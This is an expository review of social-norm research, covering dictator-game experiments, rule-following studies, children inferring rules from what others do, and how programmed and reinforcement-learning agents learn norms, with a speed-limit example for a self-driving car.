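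Bicchieri and Xiao reached a different conclusion by looking at what the dictators expected. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in the conflicting conditions, dictators' expectations about what others would do predicted their choices. Once the analysis accounted for these, their expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect.

This evidence is weaker than the title suggests because Bicchieri and Xiao randomly assigned only what dictators read, not the beliefs they formed. A dictator who wants to keep most of the money may persuade himself that everyone else keeps most of it too, or he may guess what others do from his own plans, as in the false consensus effect.

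The equal results in the conflicting conditions may fit Bicchieri's theory better. On a strict reading of the theory, people follow a norm only when they hold both expectations. Each pair of messages undermines one of them, so this reading predicts little fair sharing in either condition.

Bicchieri and Xiao also lacked a control group that received no information, so they could not tell whether the messages about fairness increased sharing or the messages about selfishness reduced it. Raihani and McAuliffe added one. They recruited 1,200 dictators online and gave each a dollar to divide. Some dictators read that most players gave at least a certain amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read that "it is suggested" that they give at least that amount. The control groups read an irrelevant fact about the ages of people on the recruitment website.

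Telling dictators what others gave made no clear difference, but suggesting an amount made them more likely to give at least that much. This appears to contradict Bicchieri and Xiao. However, the message did not identify who was making the suggestion, and dictators may have taken it as a request from the experimenters, much as visitors to the petrified forest may have obeyed the park's sign. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether dictators cared what other players approved of.

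The control groups also indicate how noisy these comparisons are. Of the dictators who read that most people on the website were at least 20 years old, 48% gave half or more, compared with 38% of those who read that most were under 50. Neither statement should have affected giving, yet this gap was two-thirds as large as the gap between dictators with a 50-cent target (56%) and those with a 20-cent target (40%).

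### Paying people to match one another's ratings

Researchers have to measure an injunctive norm before they can test whether people follow it. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked 199 people at American universities to read about a dictator game and rate every possible choice from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then picked one choice at random and paid a $5 or $10 bonus to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in their session.

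A rater who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects the others to call it very inappropriate, has the best chance of earning the bonus by giving that rating too. The bonus therefore rewards people for reporting what they think the group's standard is and gives them no reason to make themselves look good. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because raters could all have chosen it to match one another without thinking about norms.

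In survey terms, the method measures the perceived injunctive norm. Members of a group in a state of pluralistic ignorance can match one another perfectly on a standard that most of them privately reject. The married men in Riyadh who underestimated each other's support for women's work might well have done so. This is a drawback for studying people's private views, but less of one for predicting behaviour, which may depend more on what people believe others think.

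Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final amounts, but in the bully version the dictator has to take money to end with more than $5. The table gives average ratings from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

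| Dictator and other player end with | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 and $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 and $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters considered an equal division very appropriate in both versions. They judged taking $3 from the other player to be worse than giving that player only $2, although the other player ends up with $2 either way. So the norm applies to the act as well as the outcome, and a theory in which people care only about how much each player gets would not explain the difference.

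*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, which makes it less likely that raters were just defending their own interests.

### The price of acting appropriately

Krupka and Weber assume that a person chooses the action *a* with the highest utility:

*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γN*(*a*)

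Here *π*(*a*) is the money the person keeps, *V* is how much she values it, and *N*(*a*) is how appropriate the group considers the action. The weight *γ* is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Someone with a weight of zero always takes the most money.

In an example with invented numbers, Ruth and Tom each have 10 and can give away either 1 or 5. They value money at its face amount. Their group rates giving 1 at −0.6 and giving 5 at 0.9. Ruth's weight is 2 and Tom's is 4.

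| | Utility of giving 1 | Utility of giving 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 + 2 × (−0.6) = 7.8 | 5 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.8 |
| Tom | 9 + 4 × (−0.6) = 6.6 | 5 + 4 × 0.9 = 8.6 |

Ruth gives 1 and Tom gives 5, though they agree completely about what is appropriate. Giving 5 instead of 1 costs each of them 4 and raises the rating by 1.5, so only people who put a weight above 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7, on the rating will give 5.

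Now suppose that leaving the other player with 1 means taking money from him, and the group rates it at −0.9. The difference in ratings becomes 1.8 and the threshold falls to about 2.2. A person with a weight of 2.5 would switch from leaving the other player 1 to leaving him 5, without caring any more about the norm.

Krupka and Weber used this reasoning to predict two differences between the bully version and the standard version. More dictators should divide the money equally in the bully version, because every more selfish option is rated worse there. Those who don't divide it equally should take everything more often, because the gap in ratings between taking everything and the other selfish options is smaller.

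They tested the predictions on 106 dictators who knew nothing about the ratings. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% of dictators divided the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. Among those who left the other player less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard version and 52% in the bully version.

The evidence supported the first prediction. The evidence for the second is weaker, since it rests on comparing 16 of 40 dictators with 16 of 31. An ordinary test on those counts gives a p-value of about .33, so the published value of .03 depends heavily on how Krupka and Weber adjusted for class size and differences between sessions.

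They also estimated what people would pay to act appropriately. If each dollar adds *β* to utility, then moving from a very inappropriate act to a very appropriate one is worth 2*γ*/*β* dollars, which they estimated at $5.66. The people who rated the standard and bully versions also rated games from earlier experiments. In one of these, which Weber ran with Edward Lazear and Ulrike Malmendier, dictators could secretly leave with $10, and the other player would never learn that there was a game. This option reduced average giving by about half. Raters considered leaving only slightly inappropriate (−0.07), compared with −0.80 for playing and keeping everything, and the estimated dollar value was almost the same as before, at $5.68.

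Krupka and Weber conclude that the amount dictators will give up to follow a norm is fairly stable, at about $5, but their estimate was only $2.67 in a third experiment, where dictators could take a dollar from the other player. The estimate also combines several motives. A dictator may refuse to take money because people would disapprove or because she would feel like a thief, and either motive would raise it. The model has no separate term for what other people do, so it can't be used to test Bicchieri's claim that people follow norms only when they expect others to.

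### A rule with no purpose

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, measured respect for rules, incentives, expectations and concern for others in the same task. Their experiments involved 14,034 people, most recruited online in the United States. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The instructions said the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Participants could ignore the light without penalty, and doing so affected nobody else.

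Even so, 70% waited. The share fell to 58% when participants first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or not waiting, so some of those who waited without being asked these questions had probably not thought about the cost. Among 103 students in a laboratory, 60% waited, and the rate was about the same in a version with no traffic light. People therefore probably did not wait only out of habit from real roads, or because they were careless online.

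Gächter and colleagues next looked at expectations. About 80% of people who only read about the task thought most others would consider waiting very appropriate, and they typically guessed that 60% would wait. Participants in other groups said what they would do at different levels of disapproval or compliance:

| Share of others who disapprove of breaking the rule, or who follow it | Would follow, given that share's disapproval | Would follow, given that share's compliance |
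|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 35% | 29% |
| 81–100% | 56% | 56% |

Both kinds of expectation mattered by similar amounts. About 30% of participants followed the rule only when enough others followed it or disapproved of breaking it. These participants come closest to having the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition. Around 20% always followed the rule, and about 30% never did. The rest gave answers that did not rise steadily with the share of others who followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it.

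Gächter and colleagues attribute an intrinsic respect for rules to the people who always followed the rule. This probably overstates how many people would follow it unconditionally. Each participant answered questions about either disapproval or compliance, but not both, so someone who would wait however few people disapproved might not have waited if she had learned that nobody else waited.

What people said they would do also roughly matched what they did when they could see others. Participants repeated the task while circles on the screen replayed the moves of up to six earlier participants. When no earlier participants were shown, 77% waited. This share fell by about eight percentage points when one person in a group of two or more broke the rule, and to 55% when all six people in a group did. Watching people obey the rule made little difference. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*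 (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing others break a rule leads people to break it.

In a last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added reasons to obey one at a time.

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Followed the rule | Would follow it whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| A charity loses a dollar | 61% | 39% |
| A charity loses a dollar, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
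| A charity loses a dollar, and a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

A small risk of punishment had almost no effect, while a large one raised compliance by 16 points. Even with the large risk, more than a fifth of participants broke the rule, although waiting earned more on average. Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and expectations explain most of the compliance, and that penalties and concern for others add to it. This seems right for a rule that costs less than a dollar to follow, but far fewer people might obey without a penalty if it cost a week's wages.

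A more basic worry is that participants may have waited to please the experimenters, who had made up the rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is by nature a demand, and that they set out to study how people respond to that demand. This reply works for rules that come from an authority, such as traffic laws, but less well for social norms, which often have no author to please.

### Paying to punish

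Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) tested whether people will pay to enforce a norm when they gain nothing by doing so. In their version of the dictator game, a third player saw how the dictator had divided the money and could spend some of their own to reduce the dictator's earnings. Many third players did so, and they spent more when the dictator had given less.

The third player could not get any money back, and the dictator had done nothing to him, so *third-party punishment* is good evidence that people think dictators ought to divide the money fairly. A purely descriptive norm would give the third player no obvious reason to pay to punish. This punishment also supports the role of sanctions in Bicchieri's definition, since a dictator who expects strangers to punish him may be right.

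The third player may punish for other reasons. He may resent ending up poorer than a dictator who keeps everything, or he may punish just to take part if the experiment gives him nothing else to do. People outside the laboratory have other options, including walking away, and respondents in the survey of 57 societies often considered doing nothing the most appropriate response to minor violations.

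Willingness to punish also varies between societies. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran the game in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with students in Atlanta. The villagers were much less willing than the students to pay to punish. In another game, where a player can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing, most villagers accepted even an offer of zero. Refusing to punish is poor evidence that a group lacks a norm of fairness, because its members may enforce the norm in ways the game does not allow.

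### From small stakes to everyday conduct

In most of these games, players can lose no more than a few dollars. Raihani and McAuliffe cite an online experiment in which Americans playing the dictator game behaved no differently with $1, $5 or $10 to divide. This suggests that games with small stakes can be compared, but $10 is still a small sum for most Americans, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave with larger stakes.

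Where the money comes from may matter more. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) had dictators earn their money by answering quiz questions, and giving almost disappeared. Most money outside the laboratory is earned, so the usual experiments, in which people share a windfall, are a poor guide to how much of their wages they would give to a stranger.

The economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that behaviour in games is too sensitive to small details for researchers to generalise from it. Krupka and Weber reply that everyday behaviour is just as sensitive. People tip in a coffee shop but not in a fast-food restaurant, and they tip more in the United States than in Europe. If differences in norms explain this variation, the amount people give can change even when their willingness to pay for acting appropriately stays the same.

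Their reply implies that games are useful for learning how people respond when norms change, but not for predicting how generous or obedient people will be elsewhere. To predict that, a researcher would have to measure the norm in the new setting and check that people there care about it as much as players do. The estimate of $2.67 suggests that how much people care can vary even between dictator games.

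Some evidence suggests that the games measure lasting tendencies. When the same people did another rule-following task twice, a month apart, they behaved consistently as individuals, and the overall rates of rule-following were 61% and 62%. People who follow rules in such tasks are also more likely to cooperate in other games if their partners do. But these findings only compare behavior across artificial tasks.

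Researchers can also use the matching task in the setting they want to study. Krupka and Weber describe work by Stephen Burks and Krupka, who used it in a firm to compare what financial advisers and their supervisors thought was appropriate in dealing with clients. Mismatches between perceived norms were associated with dissatisfaction at work. The dissatisfied advisers may have had other reasons to be unhappy, but the ratings at least concerned decisions they faced in their jobs.

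## How people infer what is right from what is common

Bicchieri treats beliefs about what others do and beliefs about what they think one ought to do as separate expectations. An experimenter can mention only one of them, but people may infer the other. If Priya finds the office sink full of dirty mugs every morning, she has learned only that her colleagues don't wash them, but she will probably conclude that nobody minds, and she may come to think that leaving a mug in the sink is all right.

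Her conclusion that nobody minds is a claim about the injunctive norm, and the dirty mugs are reasonable evidence for it. Her conclusion that it is all right is a separate one, a moral judgement of her own. Philosophers often cite David Hume for the point that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. Psychologists have studied both steps in children and adults.

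### Three-year-olds and a puppet

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German-speaking families. In one task, an adult used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. A puppet named Max then said he would dax, but tilted the board instead. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

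Three-year-olds said things like "No! It does not go like this!" more often when Max had made a mistake than in the control condition. Two-year-olds rarely said such things, but if plain commands such as "Take the stick!" also count as protest, both age groups protested more after a mistake.

In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds all learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build, and both times he just built with the blocks. Children protested far more when he had said he would join the game. The average difference between the two cases was about 1.5 times the standard deviation of that difference across children. Their protests therefore didn't come only from attachment to one way of handling the blocks.

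The children may still not have been enforcing a social norm. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game differ in kind from social norms. Somebody who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, and a child who corrects Max may mean only that what he is doing isn't daxing. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also questions how much protest can show about children's understanding of norms. In any case, the adult had told the children which action was the mistake, so they didn't need to infer it.

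### A rule from a single act

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, ran two experiments without the game, the new word or the instruction, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, a woman took junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pulling a piece of bark towards her with a hooked branch. Some children saw her demonstrate this, while others saw a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident ("Oops!"). Max later moved the bark in a different way.

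The first experiment was similar, but the objects came from the woman's own bag and some were manufactured tools. Each child had four trials, and the table gives the share of trials in which children protested.

| | Demonstration | Stranger, on purpose | Stranger, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the woman's bag | 39% | 28% | 9% |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 23% | 20% | 5% |

Schmidt and colleagues compared the two deliberate conditions, taken together, with the accidental one and found a significant difference in both experiments. The stranger's deliberate act is more interesting because she was not teaching anyone. Comparing it alone with the accident gives p-values of about .08 and .06 in ordinary t-tests. Neither result is conclusive, but the two are consistent, and together they make chance an unlikely explanation.

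The protest scores also include telling an adult "He does it differently!", which describes what Max did without calling it wrong. But some children may have thought Max was wrong and been too shy to say so. In the daxing experiment, the children who corrected Max more readily during the warm-up also protested more later.

A single act by a stranger doesn't show what is common, so these children were inferring a rule from intention rather than frequency. Slightly older children seem to notice how many people do something. *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood* compared an action that several members of a group performed with one that a single member performed just as often. Preschoolers were more likely to prefer one person over another when the group agreed, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, they preferred to learn from someone who did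 something new.

### Hibbles who eat like Glerks

*So it is, so it shall be* (Roberts, Gelman and Ho, 2016) directly tested whether children turn a group's habits into rules. Children aged 4 to 13 and some adults learned about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, whose habits differed in morally neutral ways, such as what they ate. The participants then judged individual Hibbles and Glerks who behaved like their own group or like the other one, such as a Hibble who played with the toys Glerks usually play with.

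Children thought it was bad for a member of one made-up group, the Hibbles, to behave like a member of another, the Glerks, though older children disapproved less, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that when the behavior was listening to a certain kind of music, some children explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed", even though nobody had told them about such a rule.

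In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Steven Roberts recalls brushing the hair of his sister's Barbie doll as a child when his best friend ran over and yelled, "You play with dolls!" The friend had only described what he saw, but both boys understood it as an accusation.

Later work suggests that the effect extends beyond invented groups. In *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues report two preregistered studies with 234 American children aged 6 to 9. The children's beliefs about whether people should do something depended partly on how common they were told it was.

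### Adults

The adults in Roberts, Gelman and Ho's experiment did not judge the Hibbles as the children did, but experiments with other material suggest that adults still infer what is right from what is common.

In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) first used the implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. People usually sort faster when two categories that they associate share a key. The test showed a strong association between "common" and "moral". This could simply reflect experience, since most of the behaviour people see is acceptable, and people can associate two ideas without inferring one from the other.

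In further experiments, participants who learned that a behaviour was common tended to conclude that people approved of it, and vice versa. They also confused the two kinds of information when recalling them. Learning how common a behaviour was also affected their own moral judgements, and Hume's point concerns this step from what is common to what is right.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in six studies with 2,671 adults. After learning how common a behaviour was, participants changed their beliefs about whether people should do it. The studies used real behaviours, about which participants already had opinions. This probably left less room for the information to change their minds, but it makes the result more relevant to everyday life than findings about invented groups such as Glerks.

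*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how often people acted selfishly or generously. Participants judged common behaviour more favourably, and were less inclined to punish selfishness when many people were selfish. Björn Lindström suggested to Karolinska Institutet (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time. If people punish selfishness less as it spreads, being selfish becomes safer, and more people may do it. The same process would protect generosity where most people are already generous.

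Adults may have differed from children over the Hibbles because they saw nothing moral in the choice of a toy. Selfishness is already a moral matter, and adults may use its frequency to judge how bad it is, but not to decide whether a rule exists. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving the same adults both kinds of material.

*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* used a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, including casual sex and cheating on taxes. People who thought a given behaviour was more frequent tended to find it more justified. Each person also tended to find the behaviours she considered frequent more justified than those she considered rare.

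The causation behind these correlations could run the other way. A man who cheats on his taxes has a reason both to excuse cheating and to say that everyone does it. As the researchers predicted, the correlations were stronger among less religious people. They reasoned that religious people can take their judgements from religious authorities. But if very religious people condemn all eight behaviours, their ratings hardly vary, which alone would weaken the correlations.

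If people infer approval from behaviour, the usual explanation of why descriptive norms work is incomplete. Cialdini and colleagues say people copy the majority because it is probably doing something sensible. Eriksson and Strimling (2015) point out that avoiding disapproval is usually sensible too, so a descriptive norm should influence people partly as evidence of an injunctive one. In Bicchieri and Xiao's game, a dictator who read that most others had been selfish may also have concluded that few people disapproved of selfishness.

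### What people call normal

When people think about what is normal, they combine the two kinds of norm, mixing their sense of what is typical with their sense of what is ideal, as Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe explain in *The Normalization Trap* in The New York Times. Bear and Knobe (2017) asked people about the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things. People put average television watching at 4 hours a day and the ideal at 2.5, and the amount they called normal lay between the two.

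One can write the idea as a weighted average:

normal = *w* × average + (1 − *w*) × ideal

If people give the average and the ideal equal weight (*w* = 0.5), the amount of television they consider normal is 3.25 hours. If they then believe that the average has risen to 6 hours, the amount they consider normal rises to 4.25 hours, although their ideal hasn't changed. A behaviour that spreads can therefore come to seem normal even to people whose opinion of it hasn't improved.

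An in-between answer for a whole group doesn't prove that each person blends the average with the healthy. If half of the participants took "normal" to mean average and the other half took it to mean healthy, the group's mean answer would also fall in between. Either way, a researcher who asks how much drinking is "normal" at a university can't tell whether the answers concern what students do or what they ought to do.

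### When the shortcut works

Inferring approval from frequency is often good reasoning. Suppose a newcomer to a country knows that its people approve of 50 out of 100 unfamiliar practices and disapprove of the other 50, but not which are which. People do what they approve of more often, so the practices might divide like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| People approve | 30 | 20 |
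| People disapprove | 5 | 45 |

Before she has watched anyone, the chance that people approve of a given practice is 50%. If she sees that the practice is common, the chance rises to 30 in 35, or 86%. If she sees that it is rare, the chance falls to 20 in 65, or 31%. She can learn a lot this way without asking awkward questions. Young children have even more to gain, because almost every practice is new to them.

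People can infer what is right from what is common only if disapproval holds people back. If disapproved practices were as likely to be common as approved ones, an observer couldn't learn whether people approve of a practice from how common it is. Temptation can make disapproved practices common, as when drivers speed although they expect their friends to disapprove. Inferring that a rare act is wrong fails when the act is good but demanding, as donating bone marrow is. Both inferences also fail when people misjudge how common a practice is, as students often do with drinking.

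Inferring what is right from what is common leads to more serious errors when something other than people's wishes produced the pattern. If a profession has long refused to admit women, a child will see few women in it and may conclude that women shouldn't be there. But their absence results from the profession's refusal, so it isn't evidence of what women ought to do.

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) think that such mistakes begin with how people explain what they see. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of something about roses, such as their beauty, rather than history or advertising. If people give roses because roses are beautiful, then giving them seems a good thing to do. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account. Unlike the newcomer's reasoning, this inference doesn't involve other people's approval. Someone who explains customs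 this way would conclude that a custom is good even if nobody cared whether she followed it.

Even when the newcomer correctly infers that people approve of a practice, she needs a further reason to think it is right. Sometimes she has one, as when everyone in a village avoids a certain berry and scolds children who touch it, because the villagers have probably learned that it is harmful. Their views about which toys suit boys may not be based on any comparable knowledge.

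### From judgement to conduct

Most of these experiments measure ratings or protests against a puppet. Deutchman and colleagues asked adults what they intended to do, and acknowledge that people's actual behaviour might differ. A person can decide that tax evasion is less wrong than she thought and still pay her taxes.

A few experiments measured children's own behaviour. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children of about three and a half first showed what they liked, then heard another person state either a norm or that person's own preference. The children gave up their own choice more often after hearing the norm. This shows that a stated norm can change behaviour, but the children didn't have to infer the norm from what was common.

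*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* tested whether children were influenced more by what a group did or by how it reacted when the two conflicted, and found that the group's actions had more influence. To create the conflict, the researchers had to show a group objecting to something it was doing, or approving of something it was not doing. This may have confused the children or made the objection look insincere. The researchers considered having one group act and another react, but the children might then have thought that each group had its own norms.

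Field trials measure behaviour but not the judgement that may have led to it. If the sign about past thefts did make some visitors to the petrified forest steal wood, researchers can't tell from the number of missing pieces whether those visitors also came to think that stealing it was less wrong. On Cialdini's theory, asking visitors for their opinion after they read the sign and before they reach the wood would change what they did next, because the question would draw their attention to the norm against stealing.

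## Norms in programmed and trained agents

Researchers who build artificial agents can often read an agent's estimate of a norm directly from its memory, so they don't have to ask it what norms it perceives. But they first have to decide what the agent should store, which forces them to be explicit about distinctions that people can leave vague.

### What an agent has to represent

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* that robots working alongside people must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) drew partly on that work in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* to define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it.

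The second condition separates norms from popular habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of one another as they demand queuing, so it is only a widespread preference. The definition leaves out sanctions because a community might keep a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

This definition requires a descriptive and an injunctive norm that favour the same act. It is stricter than Bicchieri's, which allows for a norm that nobody currently follows. To apply the stricter definition, an agent has to store at least five things, illustrated here with invented numbers for a library.

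| What the agent stores | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | The reading room of a library |
| Action | Not talking loudly |
| How many do it | 95% of visitors |
| How many demand it of others | 90% of visitors |
| How strongly they demand it | Talking is more than "frowned upon" but not quite "forbidden" |

Malle and his colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A short list of general rules would therefore miss most of what people expect.

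Malle and colleagues suggest representing a norm's strength on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). They also describe a proposal to represent how many people follow the norm by the uncertainty around that number. This is compact, but it could hide the cases that interest psychologists most. An agent's estimate might be very uncertain either because it has seen hardly anyone in that situation or because it has seen hundreds of people break a rule that nearly all of them support.

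### A car on a fast road

Suppose engineers want a self-driving car to learn how fast to drive on a road with a 50 mph speed limit. They record how fast other drivers go and ask local people which speeds they approve of. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Speed | Share of drivers at this speed | Share of people who approve of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 95% |
| 55 | 25% | 40% |
| 60 | 40% | 20% |
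| 65 | 15% | 10% |
| 70 | 5% | 5% |

Most drivers exceed the limit, and most people disapprove of every speed above it. If the car learns only from observed driving and copies the most common speed, it drives at 60. If it learns only from stated approval, it drives at 50.

The engineers could also give each speed a score that combines the two:

score = *w* × share of drivers + (1 − *w*) × share who approve

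With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the scores are 0.55 for driving at 50, 0.33 for 55 and 0.30 for 60, so the car keeps to the limit. It switches to 60 once *w* rises above 0.75, and it never chooses 55. If the engineers average the two answers, 50 and 60, the car drives at 55, a speed that most people disapprove of and only a quarter of drivers choose. "Using both norms" can therefore mean quite different things, and neither column of the table shows which method or weight the engineers should use.

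By Malle and colleagues' definition, this road probably has no norm about speed, because too few people keep to 50 and people don't demand that others drive at 60. A car that followed only norms would get no guidance here, which is one reason to program the speed limit into it.

The observed speeds are also weaker evidence of a norm than they look. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Queueing takes time, so people have little reason to do it unless others expect it. Driving at 60 saves time, so it can be explained without a norm. The 15% who keep to 50 give up some time, so each of them is better evidence of a norm than a driver who speeds. To weigh the evidence this way, the car would need to know what drivers want as well as how fast they go.

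### Agents that recognise a norm before following it

In the EMIL project, a European research project on how norms arise, researchers designed an agent that has to recognise a norm before it can act on one. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe how this agent, EMIL-A, works:

1. It observes somebody's behaviour or receives a message.
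2. If a message states that people must or must not do something, or that an act is right or wrong, the agent stores a candidate norm.
3. It watches whether others comply. If the share who do passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a *normative belief*. If nothing confirms the candidate within a fixed time, the agent drops it.
4. It decides whether to make following the norm one of its goals, which it does if it expects this to help it reach goals it already has.
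5. It acts on the new goal unless a more important goal conflicts with it.

An EMIL-A agent needs both talk and behaviour to accept a norm. On the fast road, an EMIL-A car would hear people say that nobody should go over 50 and store this as a candidate norm. If the threshold for acceptance were half of all drivers, it would never accept the candidate, because only 15% comply. It also wouldn't treat driving at 60 as a norm if nobody told it that drivers must.

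Cecconi and colleagues tested only the recognition part of the design, in a simulated world where agents move over a grid and colour each cell red, black or grey. All the agents try to imitate their neighbours and to avoid interfering with the colours around them. Interference depends on how many cells of each colour an agent can see:

- painting red: 2 × black cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- painting black: 2 × red cells + 0.75 × grey cells
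- painting grey: 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

An agent surrounded by four red cells, three black and two grey would cause interference of 7.5 by painting red, 9.5 by painting black and 5.25 by painting grey. Grey is the safest choice in mixed surroundings. "Normative" agents can also recognise norms, follow the most salient one and send one another messages such as "you must use grey".

Cecconi and colleagues ran each condition thirty times. Without normative agents, the whole world ended up a single colour, which could be any of the three. As the share of normative agents rose, more runs ended with two colours, one of which was always grey, and the share of grey cells increased. The researchers concluded that imitation is enough to produce regularity but doesn't ensure a socially desirable result.

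The simulation supports the first half of this better than the second. By the formulas above, a world of any single colour has no interference, so an all-red world does as well as an all-grey one and better than a mixture of the two. As Cecconi and colleagues acknowledge, the mixture is an improvement only if grey is preferable for some reason outside the model. The normative agents also exchanged messages about colours as well as recognising norms, while the imitators did neither. Agents that simply obeyed every message might have produced the same pattern without recognising norms.

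### Agents that learn from punishment

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and gradually does more of those that bring rewards. Designers choose the rewards but don't write rules for the agent's behaviour.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents to forage in a world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting its effects with the berry. They were better at learning to avoid the berry when it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished anyone who ate it, because the punishment came sooner than the poison's effects.

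A second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's overall returns further. Köster and colleagues explain that a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce and comply with rules in general, including the useful one. The advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning. This might help explain why societies have so many rules about food and clothing that serve no obvious purpose. But children grow up among adults who already know how to enforce rules, so they presumably need less practice than agents that start without knowing how to punish.

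The researchers had decided in advance which berries were taboo. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, had agents learn the standard from one another instead:

1. An agent that comes close enough to another can "zap" it with a beam. A zap counts as disapproval, and a decision not to zap counts as approval.
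2. Every agent sees a record of all these decisions. Each one uses the record to train a *classifier*, a neural network that predicts from an image whether the group would disapprove of the agent shown.
3. An agent earns a bonus for zapping someone when its classifier predicts disapproval. If the classifier predicts approval, it pays a penalty twice as large as the bonus.
4. Meanwhile, it learns to collect food and to avoid zaps, which temporarily freeze it and cost it points if they come in quick succession.

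In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of all the berries increases, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half of the agents get double the reward for red berries, and the other half for green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and can turn grey after eating, which lets the others see who is free riding. The second game poses a similar problem, in which a river has two kinds of pollution and apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind.

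Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary reinforcement learners that could also zap one another but had no classifier. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, groups with classifiers agreed more often on one colour or one kind of pollution and earned more reward, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and higher in the pollution game, so the agents must have gained by punishing different things rather than by punishing less.

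Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If the agents happen to plant blue early in training and zap those who don't, their classifiers learn this pattern and strengthen it. The classifiers predict quite accurately whom the others will zap, and no agent has a private opinion about what others should plant that differs from this prediction. So although the result resembles pluralistic ignorance, the agents aren't mistaken about one another.

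For these agents, an injunctive norm is just a regular pattern in who punishes whom. Among people, disapproval and punishment are often separate, as in the survey of 57 societies.

A self-driving car could be misled if it treated honking as a measure of disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars might learn local customs from drivers' honking. On the road with a 50 limit, someone who disapproves of speeding has little chance to honk at a car that has already gone past. An impatient driver stuck behind a car doing 50 has plenty of time to honk. A car that learned from honks might infer that people disapprove of keeping to the limit, although 95% approve of it. It would also treat speeding as approved whenever nobody honked.

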